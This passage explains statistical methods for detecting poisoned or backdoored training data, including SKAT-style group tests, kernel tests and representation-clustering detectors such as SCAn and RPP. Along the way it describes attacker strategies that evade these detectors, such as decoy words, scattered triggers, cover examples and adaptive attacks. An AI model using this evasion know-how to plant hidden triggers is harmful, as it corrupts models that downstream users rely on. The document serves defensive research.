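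The first row slightly understates SKAT's performance because the positives are spread so evenly across tokens. If each carrier had the target label with probability 0.8, some tokens would have five positives and others three, and *Q* would average 61, or 5.1 standard deviations above its null mean, but the burden test would still be stronger.

Neither test can find the single token in the last row. In a clean group of 20 such tokens, there is a 47% chance that at least one has all five carriers on the target label, so the pattern is very weak evidence of poisoning.

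A backdoor usually has one target, but an attacker who expected a burden test could produce the second pattern by adding decoy words that appear only in negative reviews, until the sum came to zero. This takes extra poisoned examples, and every decoy raises *Q*. A data set with one backdoor for each label would have the same pattern without any attempt at concealment.

### The null distribution of Q

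For larger groups the auditor needs an approximation. Under the null hypothesis *S*ⱼ is roughly normal, so its square is roughly its variance times a chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom (the square of a standard normal draw). *Q* is therefore approximately a weighted sum of such variables:

*Q* ≈ *λ*₁*χ*₁² + *λ*₂*χ*₂² + …

When no two features share a carrier and there are no covariates, *λ*ⱼ is *w*ⱼ²*r*ⱼ*p*0(1 − *p*0), which is 1.25 for every token in the example. In general, the *λ*s are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix of the weighted scores, and standard software computes the p-value from them.

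Overlap between features changes the eigenvalues, and so the spread of *Q*. Suppose the 20 tokens are the words of one fixed sentence, so that they all appear in the same five reviews. The only non-zero eigenvalue is then 25. *Q* still has mean 25, but its standard deviation under the approximation rises from 7.9 to 35. If all five reviews are positive, the burden *z* is 2.2, the same as for one token, whereas an auditor who ignored the overlap would count the five reviews as 100.

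The chi-squared approximation is inaccurate when there are few carriers. It gives a p-value of 0.015 instead of 0.0085 in the table's first row, and 10⁻¹² instead of 10⁻²⁴ in the second. Both errors make the test too cautious. Wu and colleagues saw the same tendency in simulations of yes-or-no outcomes with small samples and strict cut-offs.

When the outcome is rare, score tests instead produce too many false positives, as they do for single features. Chen and colleagues describe this problem in large health databases where very few people have the disease being studied. One remedy is a saddlepoint approximation, which uses the full shape of the null distribution and not only its mean and variance. An auditor would need a similar correction for rare outcomes such as system commands.

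Another way to get a p-value is to shuffle the labels many times and count how often the shuffled data produce a statistic as large as the real one. This requires no approximation, but it takes at least 50,000 shuffles to get a p-value below 2 × 10⁻⁵. A simple shuffle also breaks the link between labels and covariates, so the auditor would have to shuffle within each source or preserve the link some other way.

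### Weights that favour rarer features

With equal weights, common features dominate. Suppose the group in the first row of the table also includes an ordinary word with 1,000 carriers, half of them positive. The word adds nothing to the burden sum on average, but it raises the sum's standard deviation from 5 to 16.6, so *z* falls from 6 to 1.8. SKAT is affected more, because the standard deviation of *Q* rises from about 7 to over 350.

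Wu and colleagues proposed weights from a beta distribution, which give a variant of frequency *f* a weight of 25(1 − *f*)²⁴. The weight is 25 for the rarest variants, 19.6 at a frequency of 1% and 7.3 at 5%. This suits genetics, where natural selection tends to keep harmful variants rare, so rare variants are more likely to have large effects. In text, where *f* is the share of examples that contain a token, the formula hardly distinguishes between rare tokens. Among 20,000 reviews, a token that appears in five gets a weight of 24.9 and one that appears in 250 gets 18.5. With the same counts in a corpus of a million documents, both tokens would get almost exactly 25.

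A steeper weighting divides each score by its standard deviation, which makes *w*ⱼ proportional to 1/√*r*ⱼ when there are no covariates. *Q* is then the sum of the squared *z*-scores, and every token has the same influence under the null hypothesis. In the example with the ordinary word, these weights raise the burden *z* back to 5.9.

The argument for giving rare words more weight is that few clean examples contain a rare trigger and weaken the backdoor, and that nonsense tokens are convenient for an attacker. However, no process like natural selection makes rare words more harmful, and an attacker who knows the weights can choose a more common trigger, such as a phrase made of everyday words. The weights also have to be independent of the labels, because tuning them to the labels invalidates the p-value. Any weights fixed in advance preserve the false-positive rate.

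### SKAT-O

In practice the auditor won't know which pattern to expect. Lee, Wu and Lin (2012), in *Optimal tests for rare variant effects in sequencing association studies*, showed that the burden test and SKAT are the two ends of one family. SKAT draws the effects independently. If instead any two effects have correlation *ρ*, the cross-terms in the likelihood expansion no longer vanish, and the statistic becomes

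*Q*ρ = (1 − *ρ*)*Q* + *ρB*²

At *ρ* = 0 this is SKAT. At *ρ* = 1 the effects are perfectly correlated, and the statistic is the square of the burden sum. The combined test, SKAT-O, calculates a p-value for each of several values of *ρ* (11 in Lee and colleagues' simulations), takes the smallest and corrects it for having tried several values. The correction loses little power. In the first row of the table, even multiplying the burden p-value by 11 gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, far below the cut-off.

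They also derived a formula for the best *ρ* for a group whose make-up is known, which helps estimate power in advance. If a share *a* of the features have an effect, and a share *b* of those effects are positive, the best value is *a*²(2*b* − 1)². This is 1 for the first pattern in the table and 0 for the second. If half the tokens are triggers for the same label and the rest are harmless, it is 0.25, so harmless features alone move the best test most of the way towards SKAT.

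Lee and colleagues applied the tests to the Dallas Heart Study, which sequenced three genes in 3,476 people and measured their triglycerides, a type of blood fat. The p-values below are for the continuous triglyceride measurement, and all three tests use the beta weights.

| Variants tested | Weighted burden test | SKAT | SKAT-O | *ρ* chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ANGPTL3 | 0.0019 | 0.0089 | 0.0026 | 0.5 |
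| ANGPTL4 | 0.031 | 0.000095 | 0.00017 | 0 |
| ANGPTL5 | 0.20 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 1 |
| All 93 variants together | 0.00023 | 0.000095 | 0.000018 | 0.1 |

The burden test did far worse than SKAT on ANGPTL4, whose variants seem to have effects in both directions. It did better than SKAT on ANGPTL3, whose variants showed no clear sign of opposite effects. SKAT-O was close to the better test for each gene, and it beat both tests when the researchers pooled all the variants.

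SKAT-O gives slightly too many false positives at the strict p-value thresholds an auditor needs when running many tests. In simulations with no real effects, its p-value fell below 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ about 1.6 times as often as it should have for continuous outcomes and 1.3 times as often for yes-or-no outcomes.

### Which test has more power

Murphy, Barnard and colleagues (2026) made the most recent comparison using *RAREsim2*, a program that simulates rare variants from real human sequences. They generated 5,000 cases and 5,000 controls for each of four ancestry groups. The burden test had more power than SKAT when all the causal variants raised the risk of disease, but SKAT had much more power when half of them lowered it. SKAT-O had high power in both situations.

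The burden test's advantage depended on how many causal variants there were. It overtook SKAT only when the number of variants in cases exceeded the number expected without an effect by more than about 20%. Murphy and colleagues conclude that a stronger result from SKAT does not prove that the effects have opposite signs, since many harmless variants could also produce it.

Earlier simulations gave similar results. When Wu and colleagues made 5% of the rare variants in a long stretch of DNA causal, SKAT had far more power than any burden test they tried, even when all the effects had the same sign. The burden tests had more power only in short regions where half the rare variants were causal and all had effects in the same direction. Lee and colleagues also found that the advantage shifted from SKAT to burden tests as the share of causal variants rose from 10% to 50%.

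In the 20-token example, suppose five of the tokens are triggers with all their carriers on the target label, and the other 15 behave as expected by chance. The burden *z* is 2.5, with a p-value of 0.012. *Q* is about 50, or 3.5 standard deviations above its mean, with a p-value of about 0.002. SKAT has the smaller p-value even though all the real effects have the same sign, because squaring gives more influence to the few large scores. Neither p-value would pass the cut-off for 2,500 groups, though.

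For poisoned data, this suggests that a burden test is the better choice only if the auditor can form groups that are mostly triggers. An attacker will usually want all the triggers to produce the same behaviour, which favours a burden test, but most rare words in most groups will be harmless, which favours SKAT. SKAT-O is a reasonable default when it is unclear which consideration matters more.

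### What could replace the gene

A gene is a natural group because its variants affect the same protein. Training data has no equivalent unit, so the auditor has to guess what an attacker's features would have in common.

The closest equivalent may be a spelling family, such as all the words within one or two letters of each other, or all those that share a stem. This would group "quincunx" with "quincunxes" and "qu1ncunx". It would also help with the file-path triggers of Hu and colleagues, although the auditor can test the shared element as a single feature instead when it is easy to extract.

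Clustering embeddings could group words with similar meanings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a word or text inside a model, with similar items close together. These clusters might catch a trigger that the attacker has spread over many synonyms, which He and colleagues' screen mostly missed. However, the embeddings must not come from a model trained on the suspect labels, because such training can change a word's neighbours, as it did for "movie" in Chew and colleagues' experiment. Clusters from such a model would group words by their labels, and the test would then find the same association that had formed the groups.

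Uploader, web domain and time window are properties of examples, but the auditor can use them to group rare tokens, for instance by collecting the tokens that occur mainly in one uploader's examples or in those that arrived in one week. Grouping by uploader helps when most of the uploader's other examples are honest. Suppose an account has contributed 1,000 honest reviews, half of them positive, and an intruder then uses it to post the 100 reviews in the first row of the table. The account as a whole has 580 positives out of 1,100, which gives a *z* of only 1.8, while a burden test on its rare tokens gives 6. If the account had posted only poison, testing the account itself as a feature would be simpler.

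Chen and colleagues advise fixing groups of any kind before the analysis. This settles how many tests to correct for, and it prevents the researcher from drawing boundaries around chance clusters of positive results. Each additional way of grouping adds tests, which lowers the significance cut-off. Using five schemes with 2,500 groups each, instead of one, would lower it from 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁶. Sliding time windows lower it especially far because there are so many of them, although a plain Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary when the windows overlap.

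The auditor, unlike a geneticist, faces an attacker who can choose features to defeat the grouping. The attacker can post each poisoned review from a new account and pick trigger words unrelated in spelling and meaning. Each group then contains at most one trigger, as in the last row of the table.

### How harmless features dilute a group

Adding harmless features to a group increases the noise without adding any signal. If the 20 tokens in the first row of the table are grouped with 60 harmless ones that also have five carriers each, the burden *z* halves from 6 to 3 and the standardised *Q* from 2.8 to 1.4. As harmless features are added, both statistics fall in inverse proportion to the square root of the group's size.

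Pooling can hide a trigger that a single-feature test would detect. All 20 carriers of "quincunx" are positive, which gives it a *z* of 4.5 when tested alone. When it is pooled with 19 harmless words of the same frequency, the burden *z* is 1 and *Q* is only about 3 standard deviations above its mean, so the auditor should run the single-feature tests as well.

Other group tests do better when one feature has a strong effect and many others have none. Some combine the p-values of the individual features, giving most weight to the smallest. But *Ensemble methods for testing a global null* (Liu, Liu and Lin, 2023) explains that any group test will perform poorly against a wide range of alternatives, so a test must be chosen using knowledge of which patterns of effects are likely.

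Geneticists reduce dilution by removing variants that probably do nothing. For example, they keep variants that disable the protein and drop those that leave its sequence unchanged. An auditor has no comparable way to tell which words are harmless, since an attacker can make a trigger of almost anything, including punctuation. The auditor could drop tokens that are common in a trusted corpus and keep those that are new or much more frequent in the suspect data. This would work well for rare words such as "cf" or "quincunx" but badly for a trigger made of common words, such as "I watched this movie".

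After a correct detection, the auditor still has to work out which features are responsible. The terms *w*ⱼ²*S*ⱼ² show which tokens contributed most to *Q*, but in the first row of the table they are all equal. In that case the auditor would have to read all 100 reviews, which is still far fewer than 20,000.

### Source and topic as confounders

A document's source can confound a group test, much as ancestry does in genetics. Suppose an honest website specialises in recommendations and 80% of its reviews are positive. Its writers share unusual vocabulary, including 20 tokens that each appear in five of its reviews and nowhere else. On average, four of each token's five reviews will be positive, so the burden *z* will be about 6, as in the first row of the table, even though none of the reviews are poisoned.

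Topic is an even stronger confounder for some outcomes. Suppose that 1% of the answers in a fine-tuning set contain a system command, but 30% of the answers about programming do. If a group consists of 20 programming library names with five carriers each, about 30 of the carriers would contain a system command, while the null model without covariates predicts one. The burden *z* would be 29.

Including the website as a covariate in the null model corrects this. The model then predicts a positive label with probability 0.8 for each review from the recommendation site, so the expected *S*ⱼ for those tokens is zero. A covariate for programming does the same for the library names.

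Where ancestry varies continuously, geneticists use principal components, which summarise the main ways people's DNA differs. Liu, Sabo and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of Rare, Exonic Variation amongst Subjects with Autism Spectrum Disorders*, examined variants that appeared exactly twice among their participants. A few people had far more of these than chance would explain, and most of them were outliers in ancestry. Adjusting for principal components was enough to correct the study's tests. The researchers found no new risk genes among 1,039 people with autism and 870 without, and concluded that such tests would need much larger samples.

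The auditor could also compute a corpus's principal components from word counts or embeddings. But Chen and colleagues warn that components calculated from common variants can miss the fine population structure that rare variants follow. Similarly, the main components of a corpus might separate film reviews from news without distinguishing one small forum from another. Chen and colleagues describe a method that shuffles outcomes only among people with similar ancestry; the auditor's equivalent would be to shuffle labels only among reviews from similar sources.

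Differences in data processing are another source of confounding. The autism data came from two sequencing centres with different equipment and software. Liu and colleagues compared seven people whom both centres had sequenced, and used filters to remove unreliable variants. An auditor who combines two corpora could run a few documents through both processing pipelines and check that the tokens match. Otherwise, a difference in how two scrapers handle apostrophes might look like a set of rare features associated with a label.

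The autism study also compared two ways to combine sources, which were to test each source separately and merge the p-values for each group, or to pool the examples and test once. Liu and colleagues found that pooling had more power for tests like SKAT. If a variant appears twice at each of two centres, always in people with the disease, pooling gives a p-value of 0.06, while merging the separate results gives 0.17. SKAT also discards the direction of each effect, so separate SKAT analyses cannot show whether a word favours the same label at every source. It is therefore better to pool the data when an attacker's words are scattered over several websites, and to include the website as a covariate.

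Adjusting for source carries a risk that has no real counterpart in genetics, because the source may be the attacker. Suppose a website contributes only the 100 reviews in the first row of the table. A covariate for that website raises the expected share of positives to 80%, and the burden *z* drops from 6 to 0. The same correction clears the honest recommendation site, and an analyst cannot distinguish the two cases from the labels alone.

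The problem is much smaller when the site also publishes ordinary reviews. For the account with 1,000 honest reviews, the covariate raises the expected share only from 50% to 53%, and the burden *z* is still 5.7. For a site with little other content, the auditor could use a broader covariate, such as the type of website, and then read the reviews from any site that stands out.

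## Kernel tests and tests on a model's internal representations

SKAT counts examples as similar only when they share an exact token. If an attacker rewords the trigger in every poisoned example, those examples may have no such token in common. A kernel test avoids this problem by comparing whole examples. A kernel is a function that gives the similarity of two examples, and the test measures whether similar examples deviate from the null model in the same direction.

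### SKAT as a sum over pairs

Let *e*ᵢ = *y*ᵢ − *μ*ᵢ be the null model's residual for example *i*. Each score *S*ⱼ is a sum of residuals, so multiplying out the squares turns SKAT's *Q* into

*Q* = ΣΣ *e*ᵢ*K*ᵢₗ*e*ₗ

The sum runs over all pairs of examples *i* and *l*, and *K*ᵢₗ is the number of rare tokens they share, with each token *j* weighted by *w*ⱼ². A pair of similar examples raises *Q* if their residuals have the same sign and lowers it if they have opposite signs. Falk, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Learning the kernel for rare variant genetic association test*, write SKAT this way and note that the burden test is a special case. The burden test's kernel multiplies the two examples' burden counts, so any two carriers count as similar even if their tokens differ.

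In the example of 20 tokens, each with four positives among five carriers, *Q* was 45. Pairing each of the 100 reviews with itself contributes 25, which is also the average *Q* under random labels. The other 20 comes from pairs of different reviews that share a token, because more of those pairs have matching labels than opposite ones.

### From shared tokens to similar meaning

The auditor can replace the count of shared tokens with another measure of similarity. Martinez, Maity and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Robust Kernel Association Test (RobKAT)* that any symmetric, positive semi-definite matrix can be used. Positive semi-definite means that the double sum is never negative, whatever the residuals. One option is to square the count, which corresponds to a model with an effect for every pair of tokens. This suits a trigger such as "tell me seriously", whose words have little effect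 on their own.

For paraphrases, the natural kernel is embedding similarity. Suppose an attacker adds a differently worded version of "I watched this movie" to each of 20 positive reviews, and these versions share no rare token. With the shared-token kernel, pairs of different reviews add nothing to *Q*. If an embedding model gives every pair a similarity of 0.9, the pairs add 20 × 19 × 0.9 × ¼ = 85.5. If the labels were random, the pairs' contribution would average 0, with a standard deviation of about 6.

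The embedding of a whole review mostly reflects the film and the reviewer's opinion, so one inserted sentence may hardly change it. The auditor could instead embed each sentence separately and add up the similarities between every sentence in one review and every sentence in the other, which keeps the kernel valid. Using only the most similar pair of sentences does not guarantee a valid kernel, because the resulting matrix is not always positive semi-definite.

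Embeddings also make the "excellent" problem worse. Favourable reviews resemble one another, so a kernel test of reviews against their labels will be highly significant in any clean data set. One remedy is to compute the predictions *μ*ᵢ with a classifier trained on trusted reviews. A clean review then has a residual near 0, while a negative review relabelled as positive has a residual near 1. This helps much less with an unchanged-label attack, because the classifier predicts positive labels for favourable reviews, and only lukewarm ones would have a sizeable residual.

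If the outcome is a loss, a few pages full of typos can dominate the sum. Martinez and colleagues limit the influence of such extreme values by replacing each residual with a function of it that stops growing beyond a certain point. Using this test on skewed antibody measurements from a clinical trial, they found four associated gene sets, three of which SKAT had missed.

### Testing for independence with HSIC

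The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) extends the sum over pairs to outcomes that aren't a single number. It uses one kernel for the texts, *K*, and another for the outcomes, *L*. The auditor centres both matrices so that every row and column averages zero, multiplies them entry by entry and takes the mean:

HSIC = (1/*N*²) ΣΣ *K̃*ᵢₗ*L̃*ᵢₗ

Here *N* is the number of examples and the tildes mark the centred matrices. HSIC is large when pairs with similar texts also have similar outcomes. If the outcome is a yes-or-no label and *L*ᵢₗ is *y*ᵢ*y*ₗ, the centred entry is the product of the two examples' residuals from a null model without covariates, and HSIC equals *Q*/*N*². *Equivalence of Kernel Machine Regression and Kernel Distance Covariance* (2014) establishes this link more generally, under certain conditions, and uses it to add covariates to HSIC.

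An auditor could therefore use HSIC to test whether whole responses depend on their prompts, using an embedding for each. But the answers in any useful fine-tuning set depend on the prompts, so a plain independence test will reject the null hypothesis for clean data too. The auditor would first have to remove the expected part of each response, for example by subtracting the embedding of a trusted model's answer to the same prompt.

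*The Exact Equivalence of Distance and Kernel Methods for Hypothesis Testing* (2018) explains that HSIC, with a suitable kernel and shuffled data for comparison, is a consistent test, meaning that its power against any fixed dependence approaches 100% as the sample grows. Consistency is not much use against poisoning, because the dependence is not fixed. It weakens if the data set grows while the number of poisoned examples stays the same.

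### Comparing a suspect set with a trusted one

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares a suspect set of examples with a trusted set. It needs no labels, so it can be used on web pages. The squared MMD is the average similarity within the suspect set, plus the average within the trusted set, minus twice the average between the two. If both sets come from the same distribution, the three averages are about equal and the squared MMD is close to zero. The auditor can get a p-value by repeatedly shuffling examples between the sets.

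*Hypothesis testing using pairwise distances and associated kernels (with Appendix)* (2012) defines HSIC as the MMD between the joint distribution of two variables and the product of their marginal distributions. For labelled reviews, this amounts to comparing the real data with a copy with shuffled labels.

MMD responds to any difference between the sets, including harmless ones. If the trusted set is from last year, people will be discussing different films in this year's data, and with enough examples the test will detect that.

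The test's power also depends on how quickly the kernel falls with distance. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−*d*²/(2*h*²)), where *d* is the distance between two embeddings and *h* is the bandwidth. Suppose poisoned reviews are 0.5 apart and ordinary ones are 1.4 apart.

| Bandwidth | Similarity of two poisoned reviews | Similarity of two ordinary reviews |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.000004 | practically 0 |
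| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| 1.4 | 0.94 | 0.61 |
| 5 | 0.995 | 0.96 |

At a kernel bandwidth of 5, all reviews look similar. At 0.1, only near-copies do, and a single pair of identical clean reviews, with a similarity of 1, outweighs all 31,125 pairs among 250 poisoned reviews combined. A bandwidth of 0.5 works well here, but the auditor can't choose it in advance without knowing how far apart the poisoned examples are. The usual default is the median distance between pairs of reviews, which is determined by the ordinary reviews and is 1.4 in this example.

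The auditor could try several bandwidths and correct for multiple testing, or learn the kernel from part of the data and run the test on the rest. Falk and colleagues did the latter for SKAT, choosing the variants' weights on 30% of the sample. They got lower p-values than standard SKAT for the genes they tested, but the method failed to give large weights to extremely rare variants. If a trigger appeared in 20 reviews, the same split would leave about six of them for learning the kernel and 14 for the test.

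### Why a few poisoned examples barely move the average

Twenty poisoned reviews form only 190 of the 200 million pairs in a set of 20,000. Suppose, as before, that they have a similarity of 0.9, and that the similarities of ordinary reviews have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. The poisoned pairs still add 85.5 to *Q*, but random variation among the other pairs now gives *Q* a standard deviation of about 700, so the shift is 0.12 standard deviations. With 250 poisoned reviews, the shift would be about 20 standard deviations.

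The signal grows with the square of the number of poisoned examples, and the noise grows in proportion to *N*. The number of poisoned examples needed for detection therefore grows with the square root of *N*. MMD behaves the same way. If a share *f* of the suspect set is poisoned and the rest matches the trusted set, the squared MMD is *f*² times its value for a fully poisoned set.

This is a serious weakness if attackers need only a near-constant number of examples. The 250 documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged about 1,700 tokens. If every document in their largest corpus were that long, the corpus would contain about 150 million documents, and the shift of 20 standard deviations would shrink to less than 0.003.

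### Looking for a hidden subgroup within a class

Another approach is to look for a small, distinct group among the examples with one label. Most such methods come from work on image classifiers. The auditor trains a model on the suspect data and records each example's representation, the list of numbers from the last layer before the output. If the model has learned a backdoor, it may represent the poisoned examples in the target class differently from the clean ones.

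Tran and colleagues proposed the spectral signatures method in 2018. For each class, the method subtracts the average representation, finds the direction in which the representations vary most (the top singular vector), and scores each example by its squared distance from the average along that direction. The auditor then removes the highest-scoring examples and retrains the model.

The method works if the poison is the main source of variation. If a share *f* of the class is poisoned and the trigger shifts representations by a distance *D*, the poison adds *f*(1 − *f*)*D*² to the variance along the direction of the shift. Suppose clean examples have a variance of 4 in their most variable direction and 0.25 in the direction of the shift, and *D* is 10. With 5% poison, the variance along the shift is 0.25 + 4.75 = 5, so the top singular vector points towards the poison. With 1% poison, the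 variance along the shift is only about 1.2, so the method instead ranks examples by some natural difference, such as the lighting in a photograph.

SPECTRE, a refinement from 2021, first rescales the representations so that clean examples have a variance of 1 in every direction. The shift of 10 then becomes 20, and 1% of poison raises the variance in the direction of the shift to about 5. The rescaling requires a robust estimate of the covariance, one that a minority of unusual examples cannot distort much. An ordinary estimate would include the variance due to the poison, so rescaling by it would also set the variance in the direction of the shift to 1.

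### An attack that mixes the two groups

Both methods assume that clean and poisoned examples have separable representations. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) showed why this had usually been true. They added a trigger to 200 images from one class of the GTSRB traffic-sign data set, 0.5% of the data set, and gave them the target label. The trained model assigned the target label to 99.6% of triggered images from that class, but also to more than half of triggered images from all classes. The trigger worked largely regardless of what the image showed, so triggered images had similar representations, which differed from those of genuine members of the target class.

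They then designed an attack that ties the trigger to the content of the image. Attack images come from one source class and have the trigger and the target label. Cover images come from other classes and have the trigger but keep their correct labels. The model therefore has to learn that the trigger matters only on images from the source class. With 2% attack images and 1% cover images, it misclassified 98.0% of triggered images from the source class and 4.7% of those from other classes. Even 0.1% cover images reduced the rate for other classes to 12.1%.

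In a plot of the two main directions of variation, the clean and poisoned images now overlapped. This defeated activation clustering, a method that divides each class's representations into two clusters and checks how distinct they are. When set to catch 95% of poisoned classes, it had flagged no clean classes under the ordinary attack, but it now flagged 77.5% of them. Tang and colleagues state that the spectral signatures method also fails, but give no figures.

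### SCAn

Their own detector, the Statistical Contamination Analyzer (SCAn), uses information from all the classes to examine each one. It treats a representation as the sum of a class identity and a variation within the class. In face recognition, the identity is the person, and the variation includes expression and pose. The key assumption is that variation has the same distribution in every class, so that expressions such as smiling affect the representation in the same way for everyone. The method has five steps.

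1. The auditor runs the trained model on the suspect training set and on a small clean set, and records the representations.
2. An iterative procedure uses the clean set to estimate how much class identities differ from one another and how much examples vary within a class.
3. For each class in the suspect set, SCAn fits a single group with one identity and the variation estimated in step 2.
4. It also fits two groups to each class. It assigns the examples to groups at random, estimates an identity for each group, finds the boundary that best separates the two and reassigns the examples, repeating this until the groups stop changing.
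5. A likelihood-ratio test compares the two fits. SCAn flags a class if two groups fit much better than one.

The test statistic, *J*, is the amount by which the examples' total squared distance from their centre falls when each group gets its own centre. SCAn measures distance relative to the variation within classes, so differences count for more in directions where examples normally vary little. This lets it separate groups that overlap in a plot of the main directions of variation.

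Two centres always fit better than one, even in a clean class. Splitting a bell-shaped cloud through the middle reduces the average squared distance by about 0.64, so a clean class of 1,000 examples has a *J* of roughly 640. The usual theoretical distribution for a likelihood ratio doesn't account for this, so SCAn compares each class's *J* with the median over all classes and flags any class whose *J* is more than about 7.4 robust standard deviations from that median.

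A correct split of *k* poisoned and *m* clean examples gives a *J* of about *D*²*km*/(*k* + *m*), where *D* is the distance between the group centres in standard deviations. With 20 poisoned examples among 1,000 clean ones, *D* has to be nearly 6 before the correct split has a higher *J* than an arbitrary cut through the middle. With 200 poisoned examples, *D* only has to be a little over 2.

Tang and colleagues' experiments were at the easy end of this range. GTSRB has about 40,000 images in 43 classes, so the 800 attack images made up nearly half of an average-sized target class. SCAn flagged 0.15% of clean classes at the setting that caught 95% of poisoned ones. The team also made 10,000 attempts, over a month of computing, to adjust the trigger so that SCAn would miss it, but none succeeded.

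The main experiments with SCAn used a clean set 10% the size of the data set, but 0.3% was enough when there was one trigger. SCAn still worked when up to 17% of the supposedly clean images in each class were poisoned. It needs more clean data when there are more triggers, each with its own target class. With a clean set 1% the size of the data set, SCAn began to miss poisoned classes when there were eight triggers.

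Comparing classes with their median also stops working when most classes are poisoned. Tang and colleagues argued that such an attack would be noticed, because in their test on ImageNet photographs it cut accuracy from 76.3% to 71.1%. Aseervatham, Kerzazi and Bennani (2025), in *Variance-Based Defense Against Blended Backdoor Attacks*, tested this case by poisoning 10% of two image data sets. They measured detection by the F1 score, which is high only if a method finds most of the poison and most of what it flags is poisoned. With a visible patch as the trigger, SCAn's average score was 98.5% when there was one target class and 0% when every class was a target.

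Their alternative needs no clean data. It trains very simple networks that can learn a small patch but recognise ordinary objects poorly, so the examples they classify most confidently are likely to be poisoned. For each class, it takes the 20 examples classified most confidently, finds the pixel that most affects their classification, and tests whether that pixel matters as much in the examples classified least confidently. It scored 80.1% on average when every class was a target. However, it relies on the trigger being a fixed, visible pattern, and it scored 0% on the 200-class data set when the trigger was 90% transparent.

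All these methods use labels to divide the data into classes. Tang and colleagues tested SCAn only on images, but the same calculations can be done for a text classifier, which also has labels and a last layer. A pretraining corpus has no class labels, so the auditor would first have to create classes, for instance by clustering documents by topic, and the variation might not be the same in each.

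### The Conformal Separability Test

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks*, by Esfandiari, MacPhee and colleagues (2025), compares the predictions of a model trained on data known to be clean with those of a model trained on the suspect data. The method does not assume that representations form clusters.

The method uses conformal prediction, which gives each possible label of an input a p-value. This p-value is the share of reference examples that fit their own labels no better than the input fits that label. The labels with p-values above a threshold form the prediction set. The Conformal Separability Test computes a prediction set with each of the two models and flags the input if the sets share no labels.

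Suppose the trigger is a sticker on a stop sign. The clean model might give "stop" a p-value of 0.76 and "speed limit" 0.01, while the poisoned model gives "stop" 0.02 and "speed limit" 0.89. At a threshold of 0.05, the clean model's set contains only "stop" and the poisoned model's set contains only "speed limit", so the test flags the image.

The guarantee has two parts. First, if the two data sets are independent and the order of examples within each carries no information, a clean input gets non-overlapping sets with probability at most 1 − (1 − *ε*)², where *ε* is the threshold. This is 9.75% for a threshold of 0.05. Second, an effective attack always produces non-overlapping sets. This follows almost directly from Esfandiari and colleagues' definition of an effective attack, which requires that the clean model's set exclude the target label and the poisoned model's set contain only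 that label. An attack that leaves the poisoned model less certain can succeed in practice but fall outside the guarantee.

The method was tested with a patch trigger on GTSRB and on CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 small photographs in ten classes. The table gives percentages for a threshold of 0.05.

| Data set | Poison rate | Attack success | Triggered inputs missed | Clean inputs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
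| CIFAR-10 | 0.002 | 69.0 | 48.0 | 0.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 97.6 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 99.8 | 2.4 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 100.0 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| GTSRB | 0.002 | 1.5 | 99.7 | 0.2 |
| GTSRB | 0.01 | 87.8 | 27.5 | 0.2 |
| GTSRB | 0.1 | 99.6 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| GTSRB | 1.0 | 100.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |

The training procedure picked new images to poison in each pass through the data, so even a low poison rate could affect many images over the full training run. A rate of 0.01% on CIFAR-10 is five images per pass, or up to 1,000 different images over 200 passes.

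The test also detected some poison from a subtler attack called Witches' Brew, which slightly changes 1.1% of the training images so that the model misclassifies one chosen image that the attacker leaves unaltered. The attack worked in 35 of 100 trials. At a threshold of 0.15, the test missed 9% of cases and had a false positive rate of 3%.

These error rates are for new inputs given to the finished models, so they don't measure how well the test would find poisoned examples in the training set. An auditor without a triggered input has nothing to flag. The experiments also used clean and poisoned versions of the same data set, and an auditor with the clean version could find the altered examples by comparing the two. With a separately collected trusted set, the models would disagree more often for reasons unrelated to poisoning, and the false positive rate would probably be higher.

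### Imbalanced classes and newer attacks

Most tests of these detectors used data sets with classes of similar size. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, shrank nine of ten classes and had the attacker relabel images from the small classes as the large one. The attack succeeded more often as the imbalance grew, even with the number of poisoned images fixed, because the model was already biased towards the large class.

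Detection also became harder, because the large class dilutes the poison and the small classes give unreliable estimates of what a normal class looks like. SCAn's *J* could have a similar problem, since its value for a clean class grows with class size.

Lin and colleagues also tested Adap-Patch and Adap-Blend, two attacks that Qi and colleagues designed in 2023 to defeat the separability assumption. Like the attack with cover images, they leave the correct label on some triggered examples. They also put weaker or partial versions of the test-time trigger in the training data, so the poisoned examples have less in common.

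The table shows results on CIFAR-10 when the large class was 2 or 100 times the size of each small class. Each cell gives the percentage of poisoned images caught, then the percentage of clean images flagged.

| Detector | Plain patch, 2:1 | Plain patch, 100:1 | Adap-Patch, 2:1 | Adap-Patch, 100:1 | Adap-Blend, 2:1 | Adap-Blend, 100:1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | 55.6 / 1.2 | 29.7 / 5.3 | 11.7 / 2.8 | 6.7 / 3.2 | 16.1 / 3.9 | 20.3 / 5.2 |
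| Activation clustering | 56.1 / 16.1 | 39.2 / 0.4 | 20.7 / 17.3 | 4.6 / 0.1 | 21.3 / 12.6 | 10.5 / 4.6 |
| RPP | 96.7 / 3.2 | 100.0 / 9.2 | 87.4 / 4.9 | 66.1 / 15.9 | 86.7 / 11.2 | 69.2 / 15.4 |

The spectral signatures method found at most about a fifth of the adaptive poison. It did worse against Narcissus, an attack that leaves labels unchanged, catching 8.3% of the poison at 2:1 and none at 100:1.

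Lin and colleagues' own method, RPP (Randomized Probability Perturbation), examines each image separately. It adds random noise to the image several times and measures how much the model's predicted probabilities change. A trigger strong enough to override the rest of the image tends to remain effective despite the noise, so poisoned images have unusually stable predictions. RPP flags images whose predictions are more stable than those for about 95% of the images in a clean calibration set.

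In theory, with 100 calibration images, this limits false positives to about 6%. The reported rates reached 31%, and chance variation in the calibration set would account for only a few percentage points. This may be because the model has trained on the suspect images but not the calibration images, which would make its predictions more stable even for clean suspect images. The guarantee requires that clean images in both sets behave alike.

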